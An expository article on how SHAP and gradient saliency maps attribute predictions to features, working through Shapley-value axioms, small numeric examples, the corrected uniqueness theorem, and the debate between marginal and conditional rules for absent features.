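# SHAP and saliency maps: how they explain machine-learning models, and where they fail

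## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each piece of a machine-learning model's input, that measure how much each piece contributed to one prediction. These pieces, called features, can be the columns of a table, the pixels or patches of an image, or the tokens (words and fragments of words) of a text. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and gradient saliency maps are the two best-known ways of producing such scores. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. A gradient saliency map is a heatmap over an image or a text that is brightest where a small change would affect the model's output most.

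*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example using a simple statistical model that predicts whether a Titanic passenger survived. The overall survival rate was 32%, but the model gave one woman, an adult travelling third class, a 67% chance of survival. The attribution divides this difference among her features. Being female raised the prediction a great deal, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

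### One input, one number

Attribution methods treat a model as a function that takes in features and returns a single number, such as a price or a risk of default. An image classifier returns one number per class, so the user must first pick a class to explain. The number explained is usually the raw score for that class, before softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) preferred raw scores for generating images that typify a class, because the probability of one class can rise merely when the scores of the others fall.

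*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as a mapping that takes an input and a model and returns one real number per feature. The scores therefore depend on both the input and the model, and changing either may produce quite different scores.

This makes the explanation local. A global explanation gives each feature a single score for the whole model, showing which features are most influential on average (*VARSHAP*, 2025). That average can hide differences between cases. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to tell the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species by four measurements of its petals and sepals. Petal size mattered most for both relatives, but in opposite directions, because the model separated *Iris setosa* from *versicolor*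 by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones. A global score would correctly rank petal size first but would not show that its effect differs between the two species.

### An example with 5 to share

Most of the remaining vocabulary is easier to follow on a model small enough to check by hand:

f(x1, x2, x3) = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where the output is 5.

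The gradient lists, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. At (1, 1, 1) it is (2, 3, 3). A positive entry means that raising the feature slightly raises the output, a negative entry means that raising it lowers the output, and the entry's size is how fast the output changes. A gradient describes the model only near the point where it is computed. At (0, 0, 0) the same model has the gradient (2, 0, 0), because when x3 is zero, changing x2 alone has no effect.

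A baseline is the input, or set of inputs, to which we compare the input of interest. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that blame always involves such a comparison, because when we call something a cause, we have in mind what would have happened without it. They propose an all-black image as the baseline for a network that recognises objects. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the average of the data, a random sample from the training set, and a blurred copy of the image. In the small example, the baseline is (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0, so there are 5 units to account for.

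Completeness means that the scores sum to the prediction minus the output at the baseline. Writers in the Shapley tradition call it efficiency or local accuracy. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) fails it, since 2 + 3 + 3 is 8. Taimeskhanov and Garreau report that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature has any effect, so every score should be zero, but without a baseline to subtract, the scores would have to sum to 5.

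We can use the table to decide how to divide the 5 among the small model's features. It gives the model's output when some features take their values from the input and the rest stay at the baseline.

| Features set to 1 | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 |
| x1 and x3 | 2 |
| x2 and x3 | 3 |
| all three | 5 |

One way to calculate attributions is to remove each feature on its own from the full input and record how much the output falls. This gives 2, 3 and 3, which add up to too much because removing either x2 or x3 eliminates the 3 units they produce together, so those units are counted twice. Adding each feature on its own to the baseline gives 2, 0 and 0, which leaves out the 3 units.

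Štrumbelj and Kononenko described the reverse of this problem. The logical expression "1 OR 1" has the result 1, and hiding either value alone leaves that result certain. Removing values one at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, although together they fully determine the result. To fix this, Štrumbelj and Kononenko looked at every subset of the features, as in the table.

The score of x1 is hardly in dispute. It follows from completeness and two requirements that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss. A feature with no effect on a model must score zero, and the scores for a sum of two models must be the sums of their separate scores. The small model is the sum of 2·x1 and 3·x2·x3. Only x1 affects the first part, so it gets the whole 2. It has no effect on the second part, so x2 and x3 must divide the 3 between them. The same reasoning settles every score in any additive model,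 meaning one in which each feature contributes separately to a total. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) observes that there is no unique way to extend the idea once features interact, so somebody has to choose a definition.

An even split of 1.5 each seems natural because x2 and x3 play the same role in the formula. If x3 equals 1 for nearly everybody in the data but x2 seldom does, there is also a case for giving x2 most of the 3. Investigators similarly blame a house fire on the faulty wire rather than the oxygen, though the fire needed both. The requirements so far allow either answer, along with any other pair of numbers that adds up to 3.

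### Where the two methods came from

The older line of work comes from game theory and dates to 1953, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published *A value for n-person games*. He studied how much the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player when players can cooperate and transfer their winnings. He showed that only one answer satisfies a set of three axioms. That answer, now called the Shapley value, is roughly the average of what a player adds on joining the others, taken over all the orders in which the players could join.

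The Shapley value becomes a feature attribution when the players are features and the winnings are a prediction. Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin had applied the value to regression by 2001. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) lists their work among efforts to explain a model's loss (the size of its errors), and begins its list of works on predictions with Štrumbelj and colleagues in 2009. The 2009 method retrained the model for every subset of features. A year later, Štrumbelj and Kononenko introduced a version that required no retraining and used only the inputs and outputs of a trained classifier.

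SHAP grew directly out of this work. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented its forerunner, in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), they showed that six existing methods all explained a prediction as a constant plus one term per feature. They proved that, given a rule for what an absent feature means, only one explanation of that form has three properties they considered desirable, including local accuracy, and that its terms are Shapley values. The constant is the model's average prediction when none of the features are known.

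Saliency maps are based on gradients rather than game theory, and they don't divide a total among the features. Baehrens and colleagues proposed using the gradient of the predicted probability to explain a single decision, and used it to find which parts of a molecule made a model classify it as likely to cause mutations. Simonyan and colleagues, who credited them with a similar technique, applied the idea to a deep network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their class saliency map gives each pixel the size of the gradient of the class score at that pixel. Bright pixels are those that need to change least to affect the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object. They tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. The top-five error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network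 trained on image labels without object locations.

A Shapley value concerns the whole change from a baseline to the input, while a plain gradient concerns an arbitrarily small change to the input and uses no baseline. Much of the disagreement between the resulting attributions comes from this difference.

### Faithful, plausible and stable scores

Completeness is easy to satisfy with scores that badly misrepresent the model, such as (5, 0, 0) in the small example, which add up to 5. These scores lack faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one that a judge reads next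 to a prediction of whether a defendant will offend again.

They also imagined a text classifier with a fraudulent heatmap, which highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflected how the classifier worked. Better decisions by users therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from the other two, and warns that unfaithful explanations can create unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails.

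Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore concluded that looking for more and more counterexamples was unproductive. They wanted researchers to establish how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

Attribution scores are stable if they change little when something minor changes. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) argues that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. It also makes sense to expect similar scores from two runs of a method that relies on random sampling, or from two trainings of the same model. But where the model's behaviour changes abruptly between two similar inputs, faithful scores have to change abruptly too.

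### Causes in the world and steps inside the network

Suppose a hospital's model predicts heart attacks, and "takes blood-pressure medication" receives a large positive score for some patient. The score means that the model raised its estimate because of that entry. It doesn't establish whether the medication raises the patient's risk. More likely, doctors prescribe it to people who are already at risk, and stopping it could do harm. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a causal effect, which is what would happen if someone changed the feature from outside, from the associations that most attribution methods compute relative to some reference data. Interpreting those associations as causes requires assumptions about how the data arose, which authors seldom state and which hold even less often. Changing one feature in the world also tends to change others, and the model's formula doesn't include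 those links.

When Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained a neural network's prediction for the same Titanic passenger, her third-class ticket counted against her far more heavily than it had in the simpler model. The facts about her were the same, so the difference came entirely from the models. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also let a neural network overfit data whose features had no relation to the outcome, and their method showed what the network had learned. They rightly considered this correct behaviour, because the purpose is to reveal what a model has learned, whether or not it is true.

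An attribution also does not describe the algorithm inside a network. One network might compute the small example by multiplying x2 by x3, while another might instead take three quarters of (x2 + x3)² − (x2 − x3)², which equals 3·x2·x3 for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that networks that compute the same function should receive identical attributions, because credit for an output does not depend on how the network computes it. They call this requirement implementation invariance. Gradients meet it, but some methods that pass scores backwards through a network layer by layer do not.

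This is slightly at odds with the definition of faithfulness as accuracy about a model's "reasoning process", since the two networks could be said to reason differently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that models reason alike exactly when they make the same predictions. This assumption avoids the difficulty by treating the two networks as equivalent. Scores that depend only on inputs and outputs will be the same for both, so finding out which network multiplies and which one squares requires examining their internal layers.

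## How the Shapley value divides a prediction among features

The formula for the small model, f(x1, x2, x3) = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, does not determine how to divide the 3 units that x2 and x3 contribute jointly. The Shapley value assigns 1.5 to each.

### Features as players in a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that assigns a worth to every subset of the players, called a coalition. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The problem is to pay each employee a fair share of the profit, given the profit that every possible group of employees would make. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is how much the coalition's worth rises when that player joins.

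Chen and colleagues point out that machine-learning models are not games by default. A model needs a complete input, so someone has to choose a rule, called the value function, for what it outputs when some features are absent. In the small example, absent features take their baseline value of 0, so including x1 adds 2 to a coalition's value, and including both x2 and x3 adds 3.

Suppose we add the features one at a time and credit each with its marginal contribution when we add it. Three features can be added in six orders.

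| Order of arrival | x1 gets | x2 gets | x3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Every row adds up to 5, so the averages do too. Whichever of x2 and x3 is added later gets all 3 units, and each is added later in half the orders.

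Many orders repeat the same calculation. In both orders that start with x2, for example, x2 joins an empty coalition. Grouping the orders by the coalition that a feature joins gives the usual formula for the Shapley value φ of feature i among n features:

φ(i) = sum over all coalitions S without i of [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and n! is the number of ways to order n things (3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1). The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For x2 the calculation is:

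| Coalition that x2 joins | Marginal contribution | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| x3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x3 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The products add up to 1.5 again. Adding a feature alone to the baseline uses only the top row of this table, and removing it alone from the full input uses only the bottom row. The Shapley value uses every row. This takes a lot of computation because 20 features form more than a million coalitions, so software often estimates the sum. KernelSHAP does this by regression.

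### Why this average and no other

Other weights are possible. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting, gives every coalition the same weight. For the small model it happens to produce the same scores, but for the model x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) it gives each feature 1/4, and a quarter of the output goes to nobody. The case for Shapley's weights rests on axioms, which textbooks now usually state as four:

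- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the worth of the full coalition minus that of the empty one. This is completeness under another name.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the worth of any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the worths in one game are the sums of the worths in two others, so are the scores.

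Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. We can write any game as a sum of simple games, each of which has a fixed value (possibly negative) when all the members of one group are present, and zero otherwise. In a simple game, players outside the group are null players, so they get zero. The group's members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency requires those shares to add up to the game's fixed value. Additivity makes each player's share in the original game the sum of its shares in the simple games, so only one division is possible.

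The small model is the sum of two such games, 2·x1 and 3·x2·x3. Symmetry requires the 3 units to be split equally between x2 and x3. In general, the Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the features involved in it.

### What Lundberg and Lee proved

Lundberg and Lee approached the problem from the explanation rather than the game. They treated an explanation as a second, simpler model, whose inputs are switches that are 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent:

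g(z1, …, zn) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φn·zn

For the small model, this becomes g = 0 + 2·z1 + 1.5·z2 + 1.5·z3. It matches the original model when all the switches are on or all are off, but not always when only some are on. With only x2 present, the explanation model gives 1.5 and the original gives 0.

Six earlier methods share this additive form, and three of them already used Shapley's formula. Shapley regression values retrain the model on every subset of features. Shapley sampling values avoid retraining and use a sample of the coalitions. Quantitative Input Influence, developed independently, uses a nearly identical sampling scheme. The other three methods had no explicit link to game theory. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. DeepLIFT passes scores backwards through a neural network, comparing the input with a reference. Layer-wise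 relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons set to zero.

To choose among additive explanations, Lundberg and Lee imposed three properties. Local accuracy is the same as completeness, with φ0 as the baseline output. Missingness requires a zero score for any feature missing from the input being explained, whereas the null-player axiom concerns features that are present but have no effect. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its score in the second must not be lower.

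Attribution methods can easily violate consistency. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) compared two decision trees that score a patient's risk of disease. One outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. The other gives the same score, plus 10 whenever the patient has a cough. An older technique, the Saabas method, follows a patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the expected output at its split. The second tree depends more on cough, but for a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas method gives cough 40 points in the first tree and only 25 in the second, because the second tree checks for cough first. The Shapley value of cough correctly rises from 30 to 35.

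According to the theorem, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency together. An additive method that satisfies missingness but produces different scores must therefore violate one of the other two.

The published theorem, however, needs correcting. It builds on a 1985 result by H. Peyton Young, who derived the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and a requirement much like consistency. Lundberg and Lee believed that consistency made symmetry redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their method adds the features in one fixed order and scores each by its marginal contribution. In the small model, the order x1, x2, x3 gives scores of 2, 0 and 3. The method has the theorem's three properties, yet it gives x2 and x3 different scores although they play the same role. Van Batenburg (2025)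 fully proved a corrected theorem, with symmetry as a separate requirement, in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. The thesis also corrects the 2017 paper's formula, whose weights can produce scores with the wrong total.

### Unique only for a given value function

Even the corrected theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function. Suppose we explain the same prediction using the baseline (0, 0, 1) instead of (0, 0, 0). The output at the baseline is still 0, so there are still 5 units to share. But x3 now has the same value in the baseline as in the input, which makes it a null player, and the scores become 2, 3 and 0. Both sets of scores are Shapley values and satisfy every axiom, so we can't use the axioms to decide whether x2 should get more of the credit when x3 nearly always equals 1.

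Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that because methods use different value functions, the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one of them. They also noted that the axioms apply to the game rather than to the model, which is what users care about. Under some value functions, a feature the model never uses can still change a coalition's worth and receive a score.

Sundararajan and Najmi restated the axioms as requirements on the model itself, with a single baseline. When features can vary continuously, the four classical axioms no longer single out one method. For (x1 + x2)³ at the input (5, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, satisfies the same four axioms but gives 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi added two requirements that, together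 with the four axioms, only the Shapley value meets. Scores must not depend on a feature's units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, and if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must never lower its score.

### Separating joint effects

The model 2·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3, in which no features interact, would get the same scores (2, 1.5, 1.5). But setting x2 to 0 lowers this model's output by 1.5 and the original model's output by 3.

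Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values to distinguish such cases. For a pair of features i and j and a coalition S containing neither, they calculate how much more the pair adds together than its members add separately:

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

For x2 and x3 this is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3 when x1 is absent, and 5 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 3 when it is present. The weighted average over coalitions is 3, and each of the two features receives half. Whatever remains of a feature's Shapley value is its main effect, which goes on the diagonal of a table:

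| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each row adds up to that feature's Shapley value. The zeros on the diagonal for x2 and x3 show that neither has any effect without the other. For the additive model, all the off-diagonal entries would be zero and the diagonal would be 2, 1.5, 1.5.

A table of pairs is harder to read when three features interact. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), every off-diagonal entry is 1/4 and each Shapley value is 1/3, so each main effect is −1/6. No feature has an effect on its own in this model, so the negative main effects are a by-product of splitting a three-way effect into pairs. Later indices can assign scores to larger groups, but the user has to choose among them. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) lists several that divide the whole prediction among interactions up to a chosen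 size, including Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values. It also lists shapiq, a software library that computes them for any model.

### Do rules for sharing money suit explanations?

Shapley's axioms describe a reasonable way to divide winnings among people. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues deny that this makes the axioms a good basis for explaining models. *Feature Importance* (2023) similarly questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean.

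Kumar and colleagues are especially critical of additivity. They consider the sum of two games rather meaningless, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and much less innocent than the others. Without additivity, one could give null players zero and everyone else an equal share, and each feature of the small model would get 5/3. That would be useless for a linear model, because features with large and small effects would score the same. They accept that additivity prevents this, but argue that it helps only when the model is additive.

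Their example is a product of independent features that each average zero. For x1·x2 at the input (10, 0.2), the output is 2, and replacing an absent feature by its average gives each feature a score of 1, despite their different sizes. These scores don't help identify which change would affect the output most, since adding 1 to x2 raises the output by 10, while adding 1 to x1 raises it by only 0.2.

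This is a good reason not to read Shapley values as the effects of changing a feature, but it is a weaker argument against additivity. The game in the example has a nonzero value only when both features are present, so efficiency and symmetry already force equal shares, and dropping additivity would not change them. The value function had already discarded the information about size by treating each feature as only present or absent. Equal shares also seem reasonable as a division of credit, since the expected output is zero when either feature is unknown.

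Adding games together makes more sense for models than Kumar and colleagues allow. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and additivity means that each feature's score for the forest is the average of its scores for the trees. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) interprets the axiom this way. Sundararajan and Najmi defend it by arguing that an attribution forces a model into a linear form, and so should preserve any linear structure the model already has.

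The Shapley value can also be justified while assuming less. Young's theorem does not use additivity, so anyone who rejects the Shapley value must reject efficiency, symmetry or his monotonicity requirement. Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) keeps additivity but shows that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of a single game. For a model, a subgame amounts to leaving some features permanently absent. Explaining one prediction therefore doesn't require additivity to hold for every possible game.

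The objection to averaging seems more serious to me than the one to additivity.

Each marginal contribution compares a situation with the feature to one without it, and the Shapley value averages over all of these comparisons. Kumar and colleagues draw on social science research showing that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and find some comparisons much more relevant than others.

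They give the example of a beetle species that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. People explaining a beetle's long wings prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over a mutation, which the other mutation could have replaced. We can calculate the Shapley values by giving long wings a worth of 1 and using a beetle with neither mutation at an ordinary temperature as the baseline. If the beetle carries both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, which agrees with the human preference. If it carries only one, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each. People would still favour the temperature, so the objection holds in this case.

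Averaging can also hide effects that cancel out. In the model x1 − 2·x1·x2, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), x1 raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, even though removing it would change the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can score zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score, and warns that such scores will mislead decision makers. In this example, interaction values reveal the cancellation by separating x1's main effect of 1 from its joint effect of −2 with x2.

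Ian Covert, Lundberg and Lee defend averaging in *Explaining by Removing* (2020). They argue that a single comparison is easy to understand, but that showing how each feature influences a model would take many comparisons, which Shapley values summarise concisely. They consider the Shapley value the most complete of the summaries they examined, because it accounts for interactions and divides up the whole output. But they concede that the best choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf values may depend on the use, and that people tend to be more satisfied with explanations that cite fewer causes.

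SHAP's developers have also appealed to intuition. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the tree that needs both fever and cough, and asked them to divide a 60-point increase in risk between the symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split. In an earlier experiment, Lundberg and Lee told 52 people about three men who won $5 together, with the prize set by the best score among them. The men had scored 5, 4 and 0, for which the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers in this and a similar task were much closer to SHAP's than to those of competing methods. These results suggest that many people find Shapley's division fair. But the participants were dividing credit, and in one case winnings, so the experiments rely on the analogy that Kumar and colleagues dispute.

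The choice of average may matter little for some models. *Explaining by Removing* reports a test on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Across 256 predictions, Shapley scores were fairly close to Banzhaf scores, and about equally close to the scores from adding or removing one feature at a time. But replacing absent features with fixed default values or uniform random draws produced scores very different from those produced by other ways of filling them in.

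## What it means to remove a feature

A credit model that takes age and income as inputs needs a number for each, so a value function that gives the model's output "without income" has to specify what to use in place of the income.

### Four rules for absent features

Let S be the coalition of present features and R the remaining, absent ones. The values of the explained input on S are x_S. The simplest rule takes the absent features from a single baseline b:

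v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

The calculations for the small model used this rule, with zeros for b.

The marginal rule, which many papers call interventional, takes the absent features from real data:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Here X is a row drawn at random from a set of background data, and E is the average over such draws. In practice, software takes a number of these rows, replaces their values for the features in S with those of the input being explained, runs the model on the results and averages the outputs. Each row serves as a baseline, so a marginal Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values computed with each row as the only baseline.

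The conditional rule, also called observational, averages only over rows that match the explained input on every present feature:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose we remove employment status from an input describing a 70-year-old. The marginal rule fills in employment statuses from people of all ages, while the conditional rule mostly fills in "retired".

The fourth rule, called path-dependent, works only for decision trees. Lundberg and colleagues wanted to estimate the conditional average quickly, and did so using the number of training rows that reached each node of the tree:

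- If a node splits on a present feature, G(node) = G(the child that x goes to).
- If it splits on an absent feature, G(node) = (share of rows going left) · G(left child) + (share going right) · G(right child).

At a leaf, G is the leaf's output, and v(S) is G at the top of the tree. This method only approximates the conditional rule. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that the shares implicitly treat the features used for splitting as independent of the others.

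The marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent, but features in real data very rarely are. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defines SHAP values by the conditional rule, then assumes independence to make the calculation practical, which turns the conditional rule into the marginal one. Also assuming that the model is linear reduces the rule to a single baseline at the average of the data. KernelSHAP, the paper's general-purpose method, therefore usually computes something different from SHAP values as the paper defines them.

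### A feature and its exact copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how much the two rules can differ. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, x2 is an exact copy of x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. We explain the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, so the remaining 1/2 has to be divided between x1 and x2.

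| Present features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for x2 differs. The marginal rule holds x2 at 1 and draws x1 from the data, so the average output stays at 1/2. The conditional rule keeps only the data rows where x2 is 1, and x1 is 1 in all of them.

Under the marginal rule, x1 adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second and x2 never adds anything, so the scores are (1/2, 0). Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first adds the whole 1/2, so the scores are (1/4, 1/4), and half the credit goes to x2, which doesn't appear in the formula. If we added a third copy, x3, to the list of features, the conditional scores would fall to 1/6 each, even if the model never took x3 as an input.

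The marginal rule has a different problem because it runs the model on inputs that never occur in the data. To find the value of x1 alone, it uses (1, 0) as well as (1, 1), and for x2 alone it uses (0, 1), but neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is in the data. With a formula as simple as x1, we know what the output there should be. A model learned from the data has had no training on such off-manifold inputs, so its output on them may be more or less arbitrary. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values, describes the output at such implausible combinations as having little practical relevance.

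The following models all give the same output as x1 on every input that occurs:

| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x2 | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x1·x2 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| 11·x1 − 10·x2 | (5.5, −5) | (1/4, 1/4) |

In use, the last model outputs only 0 or 1, yet its marginal scores are 5.5 and −5. These scores describe the formula accurately, since changing x1 alone would change the output by 11, but that hardly matters unless someone might enter (1, 0).

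The path-dependent rule can give either answer for the same function, so it fails implementation invariance. A tree that splits only on x1 gets (1/2, 0). Another tree might split on x2 and then on x1, and still always output x1. When only x2 is present, the input goes down the branch for x2 = 1, where all the training rows have x1 = 1, so the value is 1 and the scores become (1/4, 1/4). A random forest, which considers only some of the features at each split, could easily contain both kinds of tree if the copy were slightly imperfect. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that path-dependent scores, unlike marginal and conditional scores, can differ between trees that compute the same function.

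### Changing what goes into the program

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal rule by treating the model as a physical device whose inputs cause its output. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. These are usually the same, but an experimenter could enter a different value for x2 without changing anything else.

The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describes interventions of this kind. Setting the inputs in S by hand breaks their links to the other inputs, which go on varying together as they do in the data:

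E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is the marginal rule. It doesn't require knowing how the real features affect one another, because the intervention changes only the model's inputs. In the copied-feature example, entering a different x2 would not change the model's output, so x2 should score zero. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's definition was mistaken and their "approximation" should have been the definition, so better estimates of the conditional average would make SHAP worse.

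Sundararajan and Najmi found the same difficulty with the conditional rule in practice. They trained a linear model of disease progression on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The other seven still got nonzero conditional scores. In a fairness review, such scores could lead people to think a model uses a protected attribute when it doesn't.

They also showed that taking the conditional rule literally, by averaging only over exact matches in the training data, can give every feature the same score, whatever the model. This happens when no other row shares any of the input's values, as is common with continuous measurements. Knowing any one feature then singles out the input's own row, so the first feature added gets credit for the entire difference from the average prediction. Each feature comes first equally often, so their scores are equal. Adding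 a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar rows avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar a row has to be.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on measurements from smartphone sensors. They defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and found that marginal SHAP came closer to this score than conditional SHAP. But for a linear model, that score equals the marginal Shapley value, so the result was almost guaranteed and adds little to their argument.

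### Learning part of the input

Supporters of the conditional rule treat an absent feature as unknown rather than replaced. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) want v(S) to represent the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the features in S. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. In the copied-feature example, anyone who learns that x2 is 1 knows the output is 1, so x2 is informative even though the model ignores it.

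Aas and colleagues kept KernelSHAP's regression and changed only how it fills in absent features. One of their methods assumes the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, for which the conditional distributions have a known formula. Another keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal distribution only for the dependence between features. A third weights the training rows by how closely they resemble the input being explained on the present features. In a simulation with three features and a linear model, all their methods were more accurate than the original KernelSHAP when the correlation between features exceeded 0.05.

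Aas and colleagues treated the conditional Shapley values as the truth, so their test was as one-sided as the one by Janzing and colleagues. It shows that KernelSHAP estimates conditional values badly, but not that conditional values are the right ones to estimate.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives more persuasive evidence because it includes a case where the right explanation is known independently of either rule. The researchers generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value from the other 15, which made those points outliers. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy.

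A good explanation of an outlier should give its first five features the five highest scores. Marginal explanations failed in a quarter of cases when there was hardly any noise, and in two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed much less often. The marginal rule combines features from different rows, and if the hidden value was 0 in one row and 1 in the other, the combination is itself an outlier. The model correctly flags it as one, and that output affects the scores.

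In another experiment, Frye and colleagues took a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, and trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its average marginal score for sex had dropped to zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar. A company could use this trick to make a discriminatory model look harmless.

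But the conditional score for sex would also be nonzero for a model that relied on a legitimate feature that happened to be more common among men. An auditor needs the marginal rule to find out whether the program uses the sex entry, and the conditional rule to find out whether its predictions carry information about sex. Neither rule shows whether a difference in predictions between men and women is justified.

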